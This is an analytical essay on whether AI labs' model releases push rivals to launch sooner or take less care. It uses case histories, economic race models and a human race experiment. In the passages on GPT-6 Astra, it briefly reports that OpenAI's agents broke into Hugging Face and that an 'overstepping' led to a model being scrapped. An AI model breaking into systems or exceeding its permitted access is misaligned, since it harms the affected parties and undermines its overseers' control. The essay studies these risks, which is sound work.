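Google has never published an earlier launch plan, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that the company had been building a chatbot that wasn't yet good enough to release, and that in a different world it would probably have launched one a few months later. Pichai was speaking on the record and was in charge at the time, so he is a better source than most on what would have happened otherwise. But he was speaking almost three years afterwards, and the remark flatters Google by suggesting that it was only slightly behind. He did also concede, however, that Google had released a product before it was ready.

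Bard's first days fit that concession. A promotional example contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8. The case is complicated by Microsoft, which unveiled its own chatbot, built into the Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, on February 7. Google may have timed its announcement to come a day before Microsoft's, even if ChatGPT was the reason it had a chatbot to announce.

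Google also merged its two AI research groups in 2023, and by December its first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks, according to Kahn and colleagues. This is the best candidate for a case where a rival's release changed what a company built as well as when it launched. But Google had already trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of its time, by April 2022, and would presumably have kept building bigger models without ChatGPT, perhaps with less money and urgency.

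### DeepSeek's R1 and a promise to hurry

A chief executive's public promise to release models sooner seems like strong evidence that one release triggers another. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model on X, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model.

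OpenAI's plan for o3-mini was public before R1 came out. The company previewed the model on December 20, 2024, and said that it would launch around the end of January. On January 17, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that the company had finished a version and planned to launch it in about two weeks. It launched 14 days later, so R1 didn't change the date.

OpenAI released its larger model, o3, later than planned, despite having just promised to speed up. In December the company had said that o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini. In February Altman announced that OpenAI would fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision in April, and o3 came out on April 16, about two and a half months after o3-mini.

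Altman may have had other products in mind. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, on February 2, but nobody has published its planned date. R1 could also have affected who got o3-mini. On January 23, when DeepSeek was offering R1 for free, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. OpenAI also went into code red over DeepSeek in early 2025, and Altman later said that R1, like Gemini 3, had exposed weaknesses in what the company offered.

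Without the posts from December 20 and January 17, this would look like a clear case of one release triggering another, because R1 came out, the head of OpenAI promised to hurry, and a new model appeared within days. Most of the other cases look convincing partly because no one has published the release plans needed to check them.

### Launches within minutes or hours

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, but Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

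If that is right, one company moved its release by 15 minutes because of the other. It was competing for attention, since neither company could have improved its model in that time. The shared date is weak evidence of anything more, because a few same-day launches a year would happen by chance. The shared hour is also less surprising than it seems, because 10 a.m. is a common launch time for technology companies in San Francisco. Both companies were about to advertise during the Super Bowl on February 8, so each had its own reason to launch a product that week.

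A case from autumn 2026 has better evidence of motive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and quickly won business customers. By mid-September, Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, users spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in The Straits Times, reported these figures and cited three people who described Anthropic's deliberations over a model to counter Astra. Anthropic declined to comment.

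The Reuters story appeared on September 19. Three days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. This order fits the trigger claim. However, Reuters gave no earlier launch date to compare with September 22. It also didn't name the model, which could have been Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released over the next two weeks or so.

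Anthropic also launches models often enough that the timing could be a coincidence. At its launch rate for the first part of 2026, it would have had about a 45% chance of launching something in the 19 days after Astra even if it ignored OpenAI. Reuters' sources are therefore better evidence of a response than the timing is, since they at least describe a motive.

### Models that companies held back

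The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering the model to customers later, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic made the general release on March 14, 2023, at least nine months after training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Time magazine in 2024 that the decision to hold the model back was probably right but not clear-cut.

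Anthropic's restraint does not seem to have slowed its main rival, OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and decided to release their own, ChatGPT, within weeks. If this account is right, an unreleased model helped to trigger ChatGPT's release, because OpenAI was responding to what it expected Anthropic to do. Hao and Warzel relied largely on unnamed staff, and OpenAI described ChatGPT at the time as a research preview meant to collect feedback.

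ChatGPT in turn removed much of Anthropic's reason for waiting to release Claude. Anthropic has said it was willing to release the model once doing so would no longer push the public frontier forward. A rival's release can therefore bring a launch forward by making caution seem pointless, even if no one fears losing customers.

People later disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Critics objected that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never publicly committed to this. The written record narrowly supports the defenders. In *Core Views*, Anthropic said that it did not wish to speed up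 progress in AI capabilities, but it stated this as an intention rather than a rule, in a passage about what research to publish and demonstrate. Anthropic may well have said more in private, and listeners may have understood a stated hope as a policy.

Anthropic once made a firmer commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones ahead. The pressure came from what rivals in general might do, not from any single release.

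OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is a more recent case of a company slowing down while it was behind. In early August, with Anthropic's models leading the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI told the US government that it would delay Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI later said that it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of the model, for longer.

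Astra came out on September 3, less than a month after Axios reported the delay. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much time the delay cost. The delay does show that a rival's lead doesn't always override other concerns. The case also shows how easily people can misread the reason for a launch. *OpenAI uvedla GPT-6 Astra a mluví o obecné umělé inteligenci*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, presented Astra as a reaction to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released only days earlier. But OpenAI had been discussing Astra in public for weeks by then, and its safety work had at least some influence on the timing.

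Google trailed its rivals for much of 2026, but months of pressure from their better models did not lead it to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. The model missed its June launch and never came out, BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind after Demis Hassabis stepped down in August, said the company had taken "a little bit of a step back" and concentrated on its faster, less powerful Flash models. He didn't say whether the Pro model had disappointed Google.

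Kavukcuoglu also said that Google wanted to release "an early post-training output" of Gemini 4 as soon as possible. A company can launch earlier by releasing a model partway through post-training (the stages after the base model) and continuing to improve it. Google seems to have done this, releasing Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and the improved Carbon four weeks later. The BolNews headline calls this an acceleration, but Kavukcuoglu said only that Gemini 4 would come "much earlier" than the end of the year, and Google had not announced a previous date. His remarks, which The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* first reported, could equally describe a project that was on schedule.

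### How far a date can move

The cases roughly fit the rule that a launch can move forward only by the time a model would have spent waiting:

| Rival's release | Response | State of the responding company's model | Change in launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's Bard | Underlying model public knowledge for 18 months | A few months earlier, by Pichai's estimate |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Finished, with a launch window announced | None |
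| Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Finished or nearly finished | Probably one or two weeks earlier |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ready to launch that day | 15 minutes earlier |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably in safety evaluation | Unknown |

Google could bring its chatbot launch forward by months in 2023 because it had held the chatbot back for so long. OpenAI could gain far less time in December 2025, since it had released GPT-5.1 only a month before GPT-5.2. As companies release models more often, they have less finished work waiting for release, so each response should bring a launch forward by less. Companies may gain some of this time by shortening safety testing, but none of these accounts shows how much, and the employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 reportedly wanted time to improve it.

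In every row, the company already had a model to release when its rival acted. The cases therefore support the version of the trigger claim that concerns release dates, though the shifts are usually small. They provide almost no evidence on whether the model would have existed without the rival. They also show companies moving staff and computing power between projects, which is different from spending more.

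Most releases by rivals don't appear to cause even this much disruption. OpenAI had declared code reds before, over Claude as well as DeepSeek. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described them as a way of focusing on one topic. Altman expects one or two a year, each lasting six to eight weeks, for a total of 6 to 16 weeks a year. OpenAI's competitors, however, release notable models several times a month. If each one pushed OpenAI to move faster, most did so without a code red and without the press reporting it.

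The published cases are also a biased sample. Rivals' launches often fall within a week of each other by chance, so reporters have plenty of pairs to choose from. Reporters cover a "code red" memo but not an unchanged launch calendar, which employees have little reason to leak. When a company delays a model while a rival is ahead, the press usually covers it as a story about safety or technical trouble, and few people would count it as evidence against the trigger claim. OpenAI's slow release of o3 after R1 got much less attention as a response to DeepSeek than Altman's promise did.

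Case reports can also miss the slower effects of a release. Kahn and colleagues report that Google attributed Gemini 3's gains partly to pre-training, which surprised people in the industry who thought developers had little left to gain there. They also mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than its earlier models. If Google's success persuaded OpenAI to put more computing power into pre-training, the resulting model would have come out many months later, and reporters would not have described it as an answer to Gemini 3. A release can also delay a rival's later work. If the Journal was right that Altman paused some long-term research to improve ChatGPT during the code red, Gemini 3 may have brought GPT-5.2 forward by a week or two but delayed the results of that research.

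## Economic models of a race between developers

Every case report comes from an industry that already had rivals, but economists can model what would happen without them. They write down what each firm wants and what it can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan. Then they repeat the exercise with fewer firms or a smaller prize. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has measured several of the most important ones for AI.

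### Patent races

Economists first modeled races for patents, where the reward for being first is unusually clear. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) considers several identical firms that each make a single payment for research at the start. A firm that pays *x* then has a constant chance *h*(*x*) per year of completing the invention, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. When another firm joins, every firm's chance of winning falls, so each spends less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because more firms are working on it.

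For example, suppose a firm's yearly chance of success grows with the square root of its spending, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a firm with no rivals would spend enough to expect the invention after ten years. With two firms, each spends about 12% less than the lone firm, but the average wait falls to 5.3 years. With five firms, each spends about 47% less than the lone firm, and the average wait is under three years. Loury also found that the firms spend more than is best for society, because each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances.

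So rivalry can speed up research without any firm reacting to what another has done. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that firms in this kind of model have nothing to react to. A firm's past research does not raise its current chance of success in these models, so no firm can ever pull ahead.

In one model, experience counts, and the prize is big enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two firms to continue to the end. The firm that starts first, even by a day, then has no competitor. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gather enough experience to make carrying on worthwhile even against a rival. From that moment the follower could expect only losses, so it would quit. The follower can work this out in advance, so it drops out at the start.

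The follower stays in the race if it has a way to overtake the leader. For instance, research may have several stages, and the follower might get lucky and finish an early one first. Or the firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, which lets the follower catch up before the leader can respond. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and the follower gives up only when the gap becomes large. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again drops out at once.

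In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds chance to research progress, which makes rivalry matter more. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them closes.

This theory corrects the claim that every release triggers more spending. If a release brings a laggard level with the leader, both should spend more, but if the leader's release extends its lead, both should spend less. By this theory, the OpenAI models that overtook another OpenAI model on Epoch AI's index would, if anything, have discouraged rivals.

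Unlike firms in a patent race, AI developers earn money along the way and have no finishing line, so a laggard has less reason to quit altogether. It can also quit partly. SpaceXAI is renting Anthropic a huge amount of computing power, which looks a little like a laggard deciding that its chips are worth more to the leader. But SpaceXAI still develops Grok and may just have had chips to spare.

### Trading safety for speed

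*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of accidents, which models of patent races leave out. Later work on AI races often cites its short model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

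A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the most capable possible team is ahead of the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

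Suppose that the *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting another team win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

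*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the winner causes a disaster 60% of the time.

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous. For the same µ and enmity, these are the chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
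| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team only has to take enough risk to stay ahead, but it can't be very cautious if the runner-up is close.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

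This model comes close to the testing version of the trigger claim. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6. If a rival's release showed that the true lead was only 0.2, the leader would lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would double from 40% to 80%. This example stretches the model slightly, since its teams choose their safety levels only once.

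However, the connection between rivalry and lower safety follows directly from the scoring rule, under which every precaution slows a developer down. For a company with customers, some precautions also improve the product. The overstepping that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra was a safety failure, but it would presumably also have annoyed paying customers.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, and putting more into speed improves its chance of getting there first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

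Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The same critical point determines whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also allow enough safety work to lower the risk, but when there are many, they raise it. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry. The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

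### Choosing between racing and pacing

In the models so far, firms mostly make one choice and can't change it later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. It examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until it catches up.

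Development costs nothing in this model. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance together, each firm's profits therefore grow at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Take *r* = 0.15 a year, α − β = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold, and start both firms exactly on it. If both race, their capability grows by one unit a year and their profits by 10% a year. Discounting at 15% turns that into a net decline of 5% a year, and the hazard adds to the decline. The value of joint racing, as a multiple of the current year's profits, is the sum of all those shrinking profits:

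1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard) = 1/(0.05 + hazard)

If both firms pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, capability grows by half a unit a year and profits grow by 5%. There is then no hazard, so joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard is 0.02 and 6.7 if it is 0.10. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05, and above that both firms earn more by pacing.

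If two firms could sign a binding contract, they would need no other information. Without a contract, each firm must work out what it would gain by changing its own speed while the other sticks to its plan, which depends on α and β separately. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, there are three possibilities.

If the hazard is below 0.05, the firms race. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing. Its profits are at least as high as in a joint race, because its rival can be no further along. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, and will not accept the lower value of pacing.

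If the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.10, racing and pacing are both equilibria, even though both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.08 and a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race no matter what. If the firm stays on the threshold for two years, it ends up one unit of capability behind where it would have been, which, with α at 0.20, costs it a little under a fifth of its profits in every later year. It also avoids two years of an 8% hazard, which is worth about 16%. The loss is larger than the gain, so the firm races, and a rival that expects this races as well. If each firm instead expects the other to slow down when it does, both can pace.

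If the hazard is above 0.10, the benefits of the same two years outweigh the losses. A leader then gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With a constant hazard, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Faster safety progress lowers both, so if *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.02 and 0.04. Greater danger and more patient firms also favour pacing when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold.

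In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The mathematics doesn't determine those expectations, though laboratory games can show what people tend to do. The loss from guessing wrong can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. I would not read much into the exact figure, but a firm facing a loss that small might be willing to try slowing down.

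The threat of a race can also hold firms back. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and both race forever after either breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm would gain by backing down alone. A company that knows its rivals will answer a surprise release has a reason not to make one, so quick reactions like OpenAI's "code red" can encourage restraint as well as racing.

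If the firms begin far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much while still being exposed to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are.

Models disagree about whether danger deters developers from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hits every player alike, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow the race. The models differ on whether a firm's own restraint makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down holds back the frontier and so lowers the danger to itself. But if a rival is level with the leader and races regardless, slowing down achieves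 nothing, and danger is no longer a reason for restraint in that model either.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival starts racing when it finds out but never closes the gap.

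With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.06, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about 2.1 years. At a hazard of 0.055 the limit is about one year. Below 0.05 pacing fails at any lag, and at 0.10 or above it survives any lag. METR's list of unreleased Anthropic models included one that had finished training about four months earlier. In this example, a four-month lag would break pacing only in the narrow range of hazards between 0.05 and about 0.052. But the example leaves out the possibility that a hidden model speeds up work on the next one, as METR thinks is happening at Anthropic, which would make secrecy more valuable.

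Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much caution they can drop. Firms that can respond over time can use the same information to enforce restraint. AI companies are closer to these firms, at least for decisions they can change quickly. Orders for data centres take years to have any effect, so a threat to outbuild a rival is slow to carry out.

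### How much of the speed comes from the prize

To try to measure what drives the race, Gan compares a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months under racing with one that lasts 69 months under a common rule. The period begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but it also means dangerous models are around for longer.

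A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out all of them. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. In the baseline, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or 2.5 for a full year.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest strength κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the answer is

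*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Someone setting one rule for all three would accept the delay for only 0.25%. The 0.75% is three times that because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5% comes from the contest, since a laboratory that delays alone improves its rivals' odds.

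| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
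| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on what is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If each laboratory first counts all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still running, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. The contest and the neglect of danger multiply each other's effects, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to any reward for speed.

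The split also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when Gan removes it first and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, laboratories in the model would go at full speed even without a contest.

More importantly, the 18 months is an input. Gan took it, along with the 75% and the number of laboratories, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the decisiveness of the contest at the level that would lead them to do so. The model shows how decisive the contest must be if the rest of the scenario is right, but provides no evidence that it is that decisive. If the contest were half as decisive, the same laboratories would spend 8% on research and take 29 months.

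Gan acknowledges this and lists other limits. In the model, the laboratories pick one research share, keep it for the whole period, and earn nothing from customers until the end. A real developer that moved computing power from customers to research would lose sales immediately. The common rule's 0.06% is also close to a complete halt in capability research, and I know of no developer that has proposed anything like it.

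### One laboratory that slows down, and laboratories that publish everything

If one of Gan's three laboratories follows the common rule alone, the other two slow down only partly, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Gan's result is less encouraging than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals follow a credible commitment to go slowly, though rivals slow down in both models. It is also why Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to have little effect on it.

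Whether rivals slow down when one laboratory does depends on the size of the prize. A month's head start is most valuable to a laboratory with a middling chance of winning, because one that is almost certain to win or lose gains little from another month. In the baseline, the prize is three times what each laboratory is worth without it, and a head start matters most when a laboratory's chance of winning is exactly one in three, as it is at the start for three equal laboratories. A small change in one laboratory's speed therefore does not change the best speed for the others. With a larger prize, they would speed up or slow down with it, and with a smaller one they would do the opposite.

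This effect is the closest the model comes to the trigger claim, and it is zero in the baseline. The three laboratories race almost four times as fast as they would under a common rule, but a small acceleration by one gives the others no reason to accelerate. If one pulled far ahead, the same formula implies that the others would slow down, much as the follower does in Harris and Vickers.

The number of competitors also matters. Among *N* equal laboratories, one speeding up makes the others speed up only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory is otherwise worth. Two laboratories always meet this condition, but five meet it only if the prize is more than 15 times that value. The trigger claim is therefore more plausible for competition between OpenAI and Anthropic than for the whole industry. This fits the release data, in which only those two companies clearly sped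 up.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common-rule pace if each immediately published all its findings about capability. They would share a single frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would make everyone's models more powerful. Actual publication falls well short of this. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. An open-weight release shares a finished model but not necessarily the methods behind it, so Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights is at best a weak approximation of full publication.

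### Where a release enters these models

These economic models of a race can't show that one AI release causes the next, because nothing happens in them that a rival could respond to. The firms in Loury's model pay once, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, and Gan's laboratories never change their research shares. The models do support the view that companies with rivals can move faster and take less care, which is part of the chain version and part of the testing version of the claim.

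In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one visible departure from pacing can set off a race in which both firms go as fast as they can, so further releases change nothing. If AI companies behaved this way, their history would show one lasting acceleration, rather than a new one after each launch as the chain version implies. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the departure, since Anthropic was holding back Claude at the time. But Google was already training very large models by then, and there is little sign that the companies had been pacing themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's sense.

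The economic models contribute least to the date version of the claim, which has the best support from insiders. No firm in them finishes an AI model and then decides when to launch it. Even in the extended version of Fudenberg and Koh, the lag before release is fixed. Gan's contest gives a rough idea of the stakes. At its fitted strength, arriving 12 days earlier than two equal rivals would raise a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 34.0%. That gain might justify some hurry for a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the 12 days are measured at the end of the whole period of rapid progress, and launching a finished model 12 days early brings that end forward only if it also speeds up later models.

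All these models assume that being first, or at least being ahead, brings a large reward. That is easy to defend for a patent or for an AI that could outdo every human scientist, but harder for an ordinary release in 2026, when leads are short and sales don't closely follow the leaderboards. Companies may still be racing for a prize they expect later, in which case each release matters mainly because rivals use it to judge who is likely to win.

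## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

In most economic models of a race, the firms choose once and can't react to each other. Researchers can put people in a similar race, pay them based on how well they do, and watch how they respond to a rival's moves. They can also change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

### Earlier patent-race experiments

Economists first used such experiments to test the theory of patent races. In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' prediction that the leader works harder than the follower. Leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

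Later results came closer to the theory. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of players chose no, low or high effort in each round, with more effort costing more, until one reached a target and won the prize. Players tried hardest when they were level and least when they were behind. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, increased competition by cutting the profits that two level firms earned. Level firms then spent more on research, and firms that were behind spent less, especially in short races.

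Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finishing line. None of these games let players go faster by taking less care, so they can't test whether rivals make each other less safe.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe way to move

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They simplified a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) and recruited people through the online platform Prolific. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one anonymous competitor. The main analysis covers 338 people.

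In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in that round, whatever the other player does. The game lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

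At the end of the race, only a winner or players who tie can suffer a "setback", which wipes out everything they earned in the race. Their chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The maximum stays the same throughout a game.

Here is an imagined game between Anna and Ben with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's total steps | Ben's total steps | Anna's points in the round | Ben's points in the round |
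|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The game happens to end after round 6. Anna wins by half a step and has 109.4 points, worth about £2.19. She chose Unsafe in three of the six rounds, so she has a 30% chance of losing it all. Ben is certain to keep his 7.6 points, worth 15p. If he had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and each would have had a 70% chance of keeping £1.18.

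The prize is so much bigger than the payments in each round that the players are mainly competing for a half-step lead. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players can each expect 59 points if they always choose Safe, but only 27 if they always choose Unsafe. Against someone who always plays Safe, however, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round game, that move carries a risk of less than 7% and raises the expected total to about 103 points.

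### What the researchers predicted and what they found

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

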